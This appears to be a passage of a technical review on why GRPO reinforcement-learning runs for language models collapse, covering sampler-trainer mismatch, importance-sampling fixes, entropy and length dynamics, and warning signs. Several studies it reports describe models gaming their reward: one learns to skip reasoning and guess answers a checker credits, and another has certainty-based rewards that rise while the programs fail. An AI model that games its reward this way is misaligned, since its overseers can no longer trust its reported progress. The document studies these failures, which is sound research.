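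The actual error can be much smaller than this bound, because Δ describes the worst context the model could meet and most contexts have far smaller differences. The quadratic growth also can't continue indefinitely, because the absolute differences between two distributions sum to at most 2. With Δ = 0.01, the term 2tΔ reaches that maximum after 100 tokens, and beyond that a tighter bound would grow only linearly with length.

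The bound also doesn't explain why the 4B run kept improving for so long after the jump. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weights need time to drift into a region where small numerical differences have larger effects, perhaps because the loss curves more sharply there. They leave this as an open question.

### Halving the learning rate after the jump

Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch down without software changes. According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, expected progress per step is proportional to the learning rate, but the harm from gradient noise is proportional to the square of the rate, so a smaller rate reduces the harm more than the progress.

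Training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ from the start would be slow, so they proposed keeping the initial rate at first, then halving it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. They set the interval to about 1.8 times the step at which response length jumps. If length jumps at step 100, the rate halves at steps 180, 360 and so on.

They chose the factor after trying three intervals on each model:

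| Model | Length jump (step) | Interval (steps) | Interval ÷ jump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 110 | 125 | 1.1 | Stable |
| | | 204 | 1.9 | Stable, slightly better |
| | | 250 | 2.3 | Later collapse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90 | 100 | 1.1 | Little loss in performance |
| | | 160 | 1.8 | Best |
| | | 204 | 2.3 | AIME 2024 accuracy fell |

The schedule also raised peak validation accuracy and preserved more entropy than a constant learning rate. An interval of 204 steps worked for the 4B model but not for the 8B model, whose jump came earlier, which supports tying the interval to length. However, Zhang and colleagues derived the factor of 1.8 from the same runs they used to judge it. A fixed interval of about 150 steps might have worked for both models, so the results don't show that the schedule has to be triggered by length.

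They also tested whether the number of passes through the training data could instead determine when to lower the learning rate, and found it a poor guide. With only a quarter of the problems, training collapsed later than with the full set, even though the model saw each problem more often.

### Reweighting the samples

Importance sampling corrects for responses that come from the wrong distribution. It multiplies each sample's gradient by ρ = π/μ, the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. The correction works because

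Σ μ(y) × [π(y)/μ(y)] × f(y) = Σ π(y) f(y)

for any quantity f. Samples that π would produce more often than μ gain weight, and the others lose it.

Very large ratios let a few samples dominate the update, so developers usually limit them in one of two ways. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight at a constant C, while masked importance sampling discards samples whose ratio exceeds C:

Truncated: w = min(ρ, C)

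Masked: w = ρ if ρ ≤ C, and 0 otherwise

With C = 2, a token with probability 0.3 under π and 0.1 under μ has ρ = 3. Its weight is 2 with truncation and 0 with masking. Both methods make the gradient less noisy but reintroduce some bias.

The ratio can be computed for a single token or a whole response. Token-level weights correct the probability of each token given the text before it, but not the probability of that earlier text. Sequence-level weights correct both but become extreme in long responses. If every token has a log-ratio of 0.001, the product exceeds 2 after 693 tokens, and masking with C = 2 would discard every longer response. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics problems, therefore uses the geometric mean of the token ratios.

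In Zhang and colleagues' runs on the 4B model, only token-level truncation prevented the collapse. Most other versions of the correction kept training stable for longer but eventually failed more completely than the uncorrected run. Token-level masking was among those that failed. Adding the learning-rate schedule stabilized the masked run. In the truncated run, it raised validation accuracy and reduced spikes in the mismatch.

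### Training without the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests the effect of the mismatch by removing it. The paper introduces VeXact, sampling software that uses the same model code as the training software and fixes the order of every sum, so the two programs compute bit-for-bit identical log-probabilities.

The first comparison of VeXact with vLLM used REINFORCE, a simpler method that makes one update per batch without clipping. With vLLM, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Training was also more stable with VeXact for Qwen3-1.7B, which has no experts.

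They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and four updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, the result depended on how they computed the old policy's probability, which is the denominator of GRPO's ratio. When the training software recomputed it, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero by step 1,665. When they used the probability recorded during sampling, the reward fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse further. Training with VeXact was also more stable with two other random seeds, with DAPO's problems and with a small Llama model.

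Neither choice solves the whole problem. Recomputing the old probability makes every ratio start at 1, so GRPO's clipping doesn't account for the mismatch. Using the recorded probability includes the mismatch in the ratio, but the gradient still improves the policy as the training software computes it, while the sampling software generates the next responses. In a short test, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage with recorded probabilities, compared with none with VeXact.

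Reweighting came close to the VeXact result when the researchers both capped token weights at 2 and rejected whole responses whose accumulated mismatch exceeded a threshold. Rejection alone tracked the VeXact run less closely.

These experiments give good evidence that mismatch can cause a run to collapse. They don't isolate the effect of length, because the researchers did not compare short and long responses under the same conditions.

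### Entropy explosion in LongCat-Next

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model for text, images and audio, describes a run in which the mismatch between sampling and training, gradient size and entropy rose together and the reward then fell. The developers counted the responses in each batch with at least one token whose sampling and training probabilities differed by more than 0.4, and this count rose along with entropy.

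A single token could cause the trouble if the sampling software gave it a probability above 0.4 and the training software gave it only about 0.01, even when the probabilities of the other tokens in the response differed by about 0.001. The rest of the response then followed a token that was very unlikely under the training software. A longer response has more chances to include such a token, though the LongCat-Next paper did not test the effect of length.

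Truncated and masked importance sampling delayed the entropy explosion by only a few steps. Judging from their formulas, this may be because both methods limit only large ratios, and the bad token's ratio is 0.01/0.4, or 0.025. Token-level weighting gives this token little influence, but the tokens after it keep roughly normal weights, even though they follow from the error.

Averaging the ratio over a response can hide a large error in one token. If one token in a response of 4,000 has a ratio of 0.025 and the others have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is 0.999. The LongCat-Next developers therefore filtered the training data by the absolute difference between each token's sampling and training probabilities, |μ − π|. This kept the damaging data out of training and worked better than reweighting.

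Correcting for these differences can also lower entropy. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that used GSPO and discarded whole responses when the geometric mean of their token ratios fell outside fixed limits. This removed many low-entropy responses, and entropy quickly collapsed. Applying the limits to individual tokens avoided the collapse.

### When the sampling settings differ

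A similar mismatch arises when the sampling software excludes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the training software computes probabilities over the full vocabulary, the two policies differ even without rounding errors.

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) shows how this can raise entropy. Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, as in the earlier example, but the sampling software excludes the third. It then draws the first two with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16. If every sample has the same negative advantage, updates lower the scores of these two tokens but never lower the excluded token's score. With a step size of 0.5, the average update raises the excluded token's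 probability from 5.0% to 5.2% and entropy by 0.009 nats. Without the exclusion, entropy would barely change on average, as shown earlier.

GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the responses in a group, but not over their tokens. With token-level loss, the average advantage per token is Φ (the net push towards length from the earlier section) divided by the total number of tokens. This average is negative when the wrong responses are longer, as in the worked group of four, where it is −3,000/6,000 = −0.5. Long wrong responses can therefore raise entropy when the sampling software excludes unlikely tokens.

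Wang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.5-2B on MATH problems with top-k and top-p sampling and a 2,048-token response limit. About 30% of responses reached the limit. Counting these as failures raised entropy, while leaving them out of the loss lowered it. When any token could be sampled, how these responses were handled made almost no difference.

In the runs that counted overlong responses as failures and excluded unlikely tokens, entropy passed 0.5 nats by step 17 with all three random seeds. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to zero by step 50.

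The team also trained a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model for ten more steps. When unlikely tokens were excluded, entropy rose by 0.215 nats and held-out accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3%. With the full vocabulary available, entropy rose by 0.007 nats and accuracy reached 84.0%.

In the 2B experiments, token-level importance sampling left 98% of the effect on entropy in place, because reweighting can't restore tokens that the software never sampled. Computing the training probabilities over the same restricted set of tokens nearly eliminated the effect. This second correction raised accuracy to 84.2% in the 9B experiment.

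### A numerical fault or an optimization fault

Zhang and colleagues argue that mismatch is an optimization problem because lowering the learning rate controls it. The VeXact experiments support a numerical explanation, since removing the difference between the sampling and training programs prevents the damage. These findings are compatible because mismatch can be the source of the error, while the learning rate determines how quickly the error changes the weights and whether those changes worsen the mismatch. Neither study tested both remedies on the same run.

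In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separate two sources of mismatch: the numerical difference between programs with the same weights, and policy lag, which arises when the sampling software keeps old weights while training continues. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps, using an 8-bit sampling program to make the numerical difference larger, and it stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout.

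A constant difference still reduced accuracy. Training with the 8-bit program and no correction reached 26.4%, compared with 46.5% without the program. Importance sampling raised accuracy to 43.2%, and subtracting the average push towards or away from the sampling policy restored it to 46.5%.

Policy lag, by contrast, grew with the updates, and the errors it caused could enlarge the next update. When responses were sampled with old model weights, importance sampling kept Qwen3-1.7B close to normal training only until step 11. By then, a small share of the importance ratios were so large that the effective sample size had fallen below half the batch size.

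Li and colleagues' results support a feedback loop between updates and mismatch, but mainly for mismatch caused by policy lag. Zhang and colleagues made one update per batch, so lag can't explain the collapse of their training in the same way. Li and colleagues' runs also lasted only 40 steps, so the numerical difference could still grow later, as it appeared to do near step 300 in the 4B run.

The evidence on number formats is mixed. FP16 is the same size as BF16 but keeps 11 significant binary digits instead of eight, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller in the range where both formats keep full precision. Qi and colleagues recommended FP16 in 2025 as a cure for mismatch, and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the choice of format among the factors that affect entropy and stability. But when Zhang and colleagues switched to FP16, training collapsed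 much as it had with BF16. Their learning-rate schedule stabilized training in both formats.

Yu and colleagues also found little benefit from FP16. They compared it with several forms of reweighting and with their own method, calibrated importance sampling. Let p be the token's probability in the training software and ε the difference between the two programs' log-odds. The ratio is then

ρ = p + (1 − p) exp(ε)

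The same difference in log-odds changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token than for a near-certain one. A fixed cap on ρ therefore falls mainly on unlikely tokens. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of ε varied little with p, so they capped exp(ε) at 1 + λ instead. This gives the weight

w = min{ρ, 1 + λ(1 − p)}

With the default λ of 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with p = 0.1 and 1.23 for one with p = 0.9.

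The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks for three mixture-of-experts models trained on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. IcePop, another method in the comparison, discards tokens whose ratio is too high or too low.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
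| Token-level truncation | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Sequence-level masking | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Calibrated | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The calibrated method had the highest average for every model, but it led the next-best method by less than one point, and standard deviations across three seeds were mostly 0.2 to 0.8 points. A poorly chosen cap can do more harm than the mismatch. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 on the Qwen1.5 model, average accuracy fell to 8.9%.

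All three models finished with a higher average than before training, even without a correction. The comparison therefore shows which corrections improved accuracy in runs that were already working, but not whether the calibrated method would prevent a collapse like the one in Zhang and colleagues' 4B run.

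## How length and uncertainty reinforce each other until the text breaks down

A policy that spreads its probability over more tokens can continue past the natural end of its answer, and the extra text can then raise its entropy further. In some runs, this continues until the output is nonsense. But entropy has also exploded in runs where response length stayed the same, and other runs have produced longer responses as entropy fell.

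### A simple model of stopping

If the policy has the same probability h of producing the stop token at every position, a response ends at token t with probability h(1 − h)^(t−1), and its expected length is 1/h. With h = 0.002, the expected length is 500 tokens. Halving h to 0.001 lowers the stop probability at each position by only 0.1 percentage points but doubles the expected length to 1,000 tokens.

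A flatter distribution lowers the chance of stopping where the policy would normally stop. Suppose that after the boxed answer the stop token has a probability of 0.90 and ten other tokens have 0.01 each. Taking the square root of every probability and rescaling them to add up to 1 flattens the distribution, as sampling at a temperature of 2 would. Entropy rises from 0.56 to 1.87 nats, and the stop token's probability falls to 0.49. In the middle of a sentence, where the stop token is very unlikely, the same operation raises its probability. Flattening therefore lengthens responses only if missed endings add more tokens than premature endings remove.

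The chance that a real response stops changes as the response gets longer. If it were constant, the standard deviation of response lengths would be about as large as the mean. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, sampled 200 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 300 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and found a standard deviation of only about 15% of the mean. The chance of stopping climbed over hundreds of tokens. These were ordinary chat responses, not samples from a GRPO run. They treat a response as a series of segments, such as sentences or reasoning steps, with a decision to continue or stop after each one.

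A better toy model uses the segments. Suppose an answer is complete after 500 tokens. The policy then either stops, with probability q, or writes another 50 tokens, and this step repeats until it stops. The expected extra length is 50(1 − q)/q.

| Chance of stopping at each boundary | Extra tokens | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 506 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 550 |
| 0.10 | 450 | 950 |
| 0.02 | 2,450 | 2,950 |

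A fall in the probability of stopping from 0.90 to 0.50 adds only 44 tokens, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.02 adds 2,000. Length can therefore stay almost flat while the policy becomes much less likely to stop, and then rise sharply.

Repetitive responses offer some support for this explanation. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) examined distilled models that got stuck repeating a block of text. At the end of a block, the stop token was among the five most likely tokens in 87.5% of cases, but the model kept generating. We can't infer the probability of stopping from rank alone, since the fifth most likely token may have a probability of 1% or 0.001%.

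### How longer text can raise uncertainty

Each additional token is another chance to sample something unlikely, and the rest of the response has to continue from whatever was sampled. If one token in 10,000 goes badly wrong, about 10% of 1,000-token responses contain at least one such token, compared with 63% of 10,000-token responses.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested how unlikely tokens affect training. With clipping limits so loose that probability ratios could range from 0 to 5, GRPO collapsed. The early warning sign was tokens with a negative advantage that had become much less likely under the current policy than under the policy that sampled them. Leaving these tokens out of the loss did not prevent the collapse, but leaving out the text after them did. Those later tokens could have ordinary ratios even though they followed a beginning that the current policy would hardly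 ever write. This is good evidence that errors compound within a response, but the clipping limits were unusually loose and the experiment did not vary response length.

Responses that reach the length limit usually score 0, so they add negative advantages, which can flatten the distribution further and reinforce the cycle. A numerical mismatch between sampling and training can start the same process.

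Two features of GRPO can also slow this feedback loop. With equal token weights, GRPO favours shorter responses when the wrong ones in a group are longer. When every response in a group fails, the group stops contributing to the loop, but it also gives the policy no signal for recovery.

### Whether entropy drives length

Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025) found in *PEAR* that reasoning models with higher average entropy also wrote longer responses to mathematics problems. Training systems usually report entropy per token, as Yu and colleagues note, so a longer response doesn't have higher entropy simply because it has more tokens. But the models also differed in size and training, either of which could affect both length and entropy.

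*NGRPO* makes a closer comparison by applying five methods to the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same MATH problems. In evaluation, response length tracked entropy across the methods. PSR-NSR, which gives every correct response an advantage of 0.1 and every wrong one −1, had the highest entropy and the longest responses. Under PPO, GRPO and DAPO, entropy kept falling and responses kept getting shorter. NGRPO adds an imaginary correct response when it computes a group's advantages, so that groups with only wrong responses still produce penalties. Its responses shortened at first, but then both their length and its entropy stabilized.

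The comparison doesn't establish that higher entropy made the responses longer, because PSR-NSR and NGRPO both put more weight on wrong responses, which can both flatten the distribution and make the stop token less likely. The longest responses also weren't consistently more accurate. PSR-NSR had the lowest single-attempt accuracy of the five methods on AIME 2025, at 9.3% against 10.9% for NGRPO, but the highest on AMC23.

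A change of style can also affect both length and entropy. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained models to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. When only the answer was rewarded, entropy and length fell together. Adding a format reward kept both higher, with about the same final accuracy. With the format reward, nearly all responses contained Python code, compared with 35% for the base model, but the model did not work through the code to reach its answer.

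Experiments that act on entropy directly give stronger evidence. Huang, Lu and Zhang reduced each correct response's reward by however much the average entropy of its reasoning exceeded that of its final answer. After GRPO training with this reward, responses were 38% to 59% shorter than the original models'. Qwen3-4B's responses fell from 8,614 to 3,498 tokens, compared with 7,596 under ordinary GRPO. Accuracy stayed within a point of the original models' but was 1.3 to 2.6 points lower than with ordinary GRPO.

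Long responses could also have earned the reward, since near-certain filler would have lowered their average entropy. But GRPO reinforces whole responses, so if the low-entropy responses in a group were also the short ones, training would have selected for both properties, even if neither caused the other.

*GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) did the opposite, rewarding uncertainty in successful responses. Entropy recovered after its initial fall, responses grew longer and more detailed, and the models outperformed a DAPO baseline. The paper calls this a clear causal link, but the same objection applies. Sampling from one set of weights at several temperatures would be a cleaner test, because it changes entropy without further training.

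Length and entropy can also come apart:

- *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes a method that kept entropy higher than DAPO did on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with responses of about the same length or shorter.
- *DeReason* (2026) reports a run from a base model in which entropy fell from about 2.0 nats to below 0.10, while high-scoring responses kept their length or grew.
- Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to use a search engine. Entropy rose slowly and then exploded before the collapse, but response length and the share of valid searches barely changed.

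The search-engine runs are the most important exception, because they show that entropy can explode without responses getting longer. Deng, Li and colleagues trace the collapse to a fall in the likelihood of correct responses. In the run they describe in most detail, this likelihood was already falling between steps 60 and 120, while the reward was still rising. Wrong responses increasingly began with a useful search (about 60% of them by step 140), so penalizing them also made useful first searches less likely.

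Rising entropy can therefore lengthen responses, but it doesn't have to, and responses can grow for other reasons.

### How a search agent's text broke down

In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tracked how the text itself changed. They used GRPO to train agents on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. An agent reasoned, searched, read the results and repeated this up to four times before answering. The reward was the word overlap between its answer and the correct one, or 0 if the format was wrong.

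A run counted as collapsed once its reward had come within 2% of its peak and then stayed below 80% of that peak for five steps. Under standard GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 58 of 205, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at step 40 of 205, and Qwen2.5-3B at step 292 of 410.

As entropy rose, the text became incoherent. One output in the paper consists of real words in meaningless order ("Steps thus far rendered the level clearly of verified"). Another begins with a correct remark about a television station, then turns into fragments of program code, symbols and characters from several scripts. The garbled text appeared mostly in the last search round of a response.

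Entropy then peaked and fell, and the garbled text became repetitive. The agent repeated part of the tag that opens a reasoning passage, or the symbol that software displays in place of an unreadable character.

#### Why the fall in entropy was not a recovery

Low entropy means that the policy is confident about what comes next, whether that is the next word of a proof or another copy of a tag fragment.

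Wu and colleagues also logged the probabilities of the sampled tokens, which kept falling after entropy peaked. Entropy and these probabilities can fall together when probability moves from a long tail to a few competing tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and 10,000 others share the rest equally. Entropy is 1.25 nats, and the average probability of the sampled token is 0.81. If two tokens later have 50% each, entropy falls to 0.69 nats and the average probability falls to 0.50.

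They attribute the rise to negative advantages, which outweighed positive ones through almost the whole run. Training kept pushing the agent away from well-formed text that led to wrong answers, and there were too few positive updates to keep its output coherent. They attribute the fall to a "squeezing effect" that Ren and Sutherland described in 2025, in which suppressing some outputs shifts probability to the most likely of the remaining ones.

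The three-token example from the section on entropy fits both parts of this account. Penalizing a common token raised entropy, while penalizing a rare one lowered it and gave most of the freed probability to the token that was already most likely. The penalties fall mainly on common tokens while the agent still writes sensible text, but once it writes garbage, they fall on rare ones, and whichever token is most likely at that point gains the most probability.

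The opening tag was likely to be clipped most often because it began every reasoning passage, right or wrong, and so received many conflicting updates. In the paper's list of clipped tokens, two pieces of the tag have 5,486 and 5,433 clipping events, while the next token on the list has 102.

#### Testing the role of negative advantages

Wu and colleagues first supplied the tag as part of the prompt, so training no longer changed its probability. The Qwen2.5-7B run then lasted the full 205 steps, but entropy still rose. On the test questions, 7.4% of outputs had a perplexity (e raised to the average surprisal) above 50, a level at which the text was almost always nonsensical. They next reduced the penalties on searches that had probably been useful, which lowered the share only to 6.7%. When they also scaled up the positive advantages in the final answer step to match the negative ones, the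 share fell to zero.

A separate test on Qwen2.5-3B varied only this balance. When negative advantages outweighed positive ones, the agent's language degraded and the run eventually collapsed. When positive advantages outweighed negative ones, training was stable but reached a lower reward. This is much better evidence of what broke the text than two curves that move together, but the test did not examine whether growing length contributed. The agents could write at most 1,024 tokens per turn, which limited how long their responses could grow.

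### Growing length without garbled text

Responses can also deteriorate while entropy falls. Deng, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *I²B-LPO* that under standard GRPO, accuracy levelled off early while responses kept getting longer and the repetition rate of four-word sequences rose. Entropy declined throughout training, so a flatter distribution is unlikely to explain the longer responses. Repetition fits the falling entropy better, because a phrase is easy to predict once the policy has written it several times.

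The repetition rate tends to rise with length even in sound text, because a long proof has more chances than a short one to reuse a phrase such as "we have that the". Comparing excerpts of equal length would make the measurements more convincing. The plateau in accuracy is better evidence that the extra text did little good.

In another case, length grew as the reward collapsed. Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained agents to answer questions in several languages by searching Wikipedia. The reward of their baseline, a multilingual version of the standard GRPO search agent, collapsed from around step 160. They call the baseline's growth in length uncontrolled and a common symptom of reasoning loops.

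The paper's own method groups responses to translations of the same question and penalizes wrong answers that resemble each other. Its reward kept rising, and late in training its responses were about 12% shorter than those of the failing baseline agent. That gap would be easy to overlook next to R1-Zero's growth in length. The comparison covers reward and length but not entropy, so it can't show whether the baseline's distribution had also flattened.

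### Useful reasoning, padding and broken text

A rising length curve can come from three different kinds of text.

Useful reasoning contains steps that help the policy reach the answer, so cutting them lowers accuracy. Padding is fluent but unnecessary text, including repeated checks, remarks about the task and anything after the final answer. An entropy bonus can also produce padding. In a comparison by Deng, Luo and colleagues, adding one more than doubled response length on AIME 2025 but raised the score by only about one point. Broken text is incoherent and often contains no answer to check.

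Adding the entropy curve doesn't fully separate them. Entropy fell both in *DeReason*'s run, where the high-scoring responses kept their length or grew, and in the GRPO run with growing repetition. Broken text can have high entropy when it is garbled and lower entropy once it repeats.

Removing text is a more direct way to find padding. Huang, Lu and Zhang deleted the highest-entropy tokens from Qwen3-4B's reasoning and had the model write its final answer from the rest. Accuracy held steady or improved when they removed 20% or 40% of the tokens, but dropped sharply at 60%. This doesn't prove that the model could have reached the answer without the deleted tokens, because the remaining text may already have contained the result.

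A single run can go from useful reasoning to broken output. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes GRPO training of a looped language model, which passes each token through the same layers several times and learns when to exit. Mean length on MATH problems first grew from about 500 to 3,000 tokens while the reward rose. By step 120 it had reached 6,500 tokens, and three quarters of the responses hit the length limit. The mean reward fell from 0.69 in steps 61 to 80 to 0.23 in steps 121 to 140, the end of the run.

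The runaway length may have come from the model's learned probabilities of exiting after each pass through its layers, which ordinary models lack. Training cut the probability of exiting at the last pass from 0.29 to about 0.03, so the model almost stopped using that pass. In a second run, the reward could not change the exit probabilities, and the last pass stayed in use. But that run also changed the loss averaging, the learning-rate schedule and the response limit, among other settings, so the cause of the runaway length remains uncertain.

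## How well length and entropy predict that a run is failing

We can judge rising length and entropy as warning signs by how many failing runs they detect, how often they raise false alarms and how early they appear. On their own, they predict failure poorly. Some runs collapse while both measures fall, and others improve while both rise. The error rates are hard to estimate because most papers describe only a few runs, often selected because something went wrong.

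### Collapse into short answers

Training can damage a model by making its responses too short. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on a single geometry problem about parallel lines and angles. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B sometimes skipped the reasoning and wrote only the correct answer, 40. The checker rewarded these guesses, and the model began skipping the reasoning on other problems too. Mean response length fell from 510.7 tokens at step 1 to 45.7 at step 58, with most of the drop in the first 20 steps. Accuracy fell afterwards, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC problems.

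GRPO shortens responses when the correct ones in a group are the short ones, as the formula for Φ predicts. Someone watching only for growing responses would have missed this failure. But length fell before accuracy did, so the paper recommends monitoring length. This evidence comes from a single run. The researchers also trained on 30 individual problems in separate runs, and training on the ten hard ones had effects ranging from strong improvement to severe damage. Comparing response lengths across those runs would show whether a sharp fall reliably indicates a harmful run.

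In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues found a similar collapse when they rewarded a model for its own certainty instead of checking its programs against test cases. One of the four rewards they tried is the negative of the mean token entropy, which is higher when the model is more certain of its tokens on average. The table shows the results of training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems.

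| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | GRPO with test cases, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 7,300 | 731–1,049 | 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The four certainty rewards seemed to work at first, but accuracy later levelled off or fell with all of them. With the entropy reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% at step 30, above the 15.4% that ordinary GRPO reached at step 100. With one of the four, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200. The training reward could not reveal the problem, because it rose as the model became more certain, whether or not its programs worked.

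These rewards average over tokens, so they do not directly favour short answers. A model could also become certain by repeating one phrase up to the length limit, though all four methods ended with short answers here.

Ordinary GRPO also shortened responses by about a quarter in this experiment while accuracy improved, and Huang, Lu and Zhang's entropy penalty more than halved the length of Qwen3-4B's responses with little change in accuracy. A fall in length therefore doesn't reliably show that a run is failing either. The certainty rewards cut length by 86% to 90%, but there are too few runs to determine a threshold.

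### Reasoning that ignores the task

In *RAGEN-2* (2026), Wang, Gui and colleagues describe a failure they call template collapse, which the entropy curve does not show. They trained agents that act over several turns and found that an agent's reasoning could stay varied while no longer depending on the task.

Let X be the prompt and Z the agent's reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning, over all prompts, has two parts:

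H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The first part, the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. The second, H(Z | X), measures the variety among responses to the same prompt. The mutual information is the average of ln[p(z | x)/p(z)], where p(z | x) is the probability of the reasoning given its own prompt and p(z) is its average probability over all prompts. If the agent is equally likely to write the same reasoning for every task, the ratio is 1 and the mutual information is zero.

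For example, suppose an agent faces two tasks equally often and has four ways of reasoning. If it uses the first two for one task and the last two for the other, choosing evenly within each pair, then the entropy of its reasoning given the task, H(Z | X), is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The mutual information between task and reasoning is also 0.69. If it starts using the first two for both tasks, H(Z | X) is still 0.69 but the mutual information is zero. The entropy in training logs is the average uncertainty of each token given its prompt, so it follows H(Z | X) and would not change.

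*RAGEN-2* found that mutual information correlated with task performance much more strongly than entropy did. The paper traces template collapse to groups whose rewards hardly differ. These groups give the policy little information about the task, so regularization terms, such as a KL penalty, dominate the update and make its responses to different prompts more alike. The results show that a steady entropy curve is weak evidence of a healthy agent. However, the correlation is with final performance, so it doesn't establish how early mutual information could predict a failure.

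### Why average entropy is ambiguous

A steady curve can also hide opposite changes in correct and wrong responses, because the average pools them. Yu and colleagues write it as a weighted sum. If a is the share of correct responses, and H₊ and H₋ are the mean token entropies of correct and wrong responses, then

H = a H₊ + (1 − a) H₋

Suppose half the responses are correct, and entropy falls from 0.2 to 0.1 nats on the correct ones (H₊) but rises from 0.4 to 0.5 on the incorrect ones (H₋). The average stays at 0.30, so the entropy curve is flat even though the model has become more confident in its correct answers and less confident in its incorrect ones.

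This formula gives every response the same weight. Many training logs instead average over all tokens, which gives long responses more weight and makes the average entropy depend on response length. Suppose half the responses are correct, with 1,000 tokens each and an entropy of 0.2 nats per token, and the rest are wrong, with 3,000 tokens each and 0.4 nats per token. The average over all tokens is 0.35 nats. If the wrong responses grow to 6,000 tokens, the average rises to 0.37, although the entropy per token has not changed in either group. When length and entropy rise together, the entropy curve may therefore add little information to the length curve. Splitting both by correctness takes almost no extra work, because the checker has already scored every response.

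Yu and colleagues tested six training objectives on two model sizes, running each combination once, and found no stable relation between entropy and accuracy. With one of the objectives, Simoni and colleagues' GTPO, entropy fell close to zero in the first quarter of training. The table compares GTPO with GRPO on MATH500.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, one attempt (%) | Qwen2.5-3B, 64 attempts (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, one attempt (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, 64 attempts (%) |
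|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 92.8 | 36.0 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 93.0 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

With one attempt per problem, the near-zero entropy lowered the score by at most three points. With 64 attempts, GTPO solved noticeably fewer problems than GRPO or the untrained model. Yu and colleagues also estimated how many distinct solution strategies appeared among the correct responses. GTPO kept 84% of the original variety in the smaller model and 86% in the larger, the lowest figures at each size. Low entropy accompanied a narrower range of solutions in these runs, so whether low entropy counts as a failure depends on how people will use the model.

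Knowing why entropy changes isn't enough to tell whether a run is failing, either. Given the changes in the logits, the covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints. But when entropy falls, the formula does not distinguish whether the model is abandoning errors or good alternative solutions.

### Runs that improved as both curves rose

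The clearest false alarms come from the two methods in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, which reward uncertainty in correct responses. This GTPO, which is different from Simoni and colleagues' method, gives each token of a correct response a reward of 1 plus 0.1 times the ratio of its entropy to the average at the same position in other correct responses. A token with twice the average entropy gets 1.2. In wrong responses, GTPO penalizes confident tokens more than uncertain ones. GRPO-S does the same with whole responses, using their average entropy.

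The paper plots three experiments, each with both methods. Entropy rebounded and responses grew longer in all of them, while entropy under DAPO kept declining. About 10% of the GTPO and GRPO-S responses reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, a larger share than under DAPO. An engineer watching length, entropy and truncation would have seen three warning signs at once. Yet average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem was higher than with GRPO or DAPO:

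| Model and benchmark | GRPO (%) | DAPO (%) | GTPO (%) | GRPO-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
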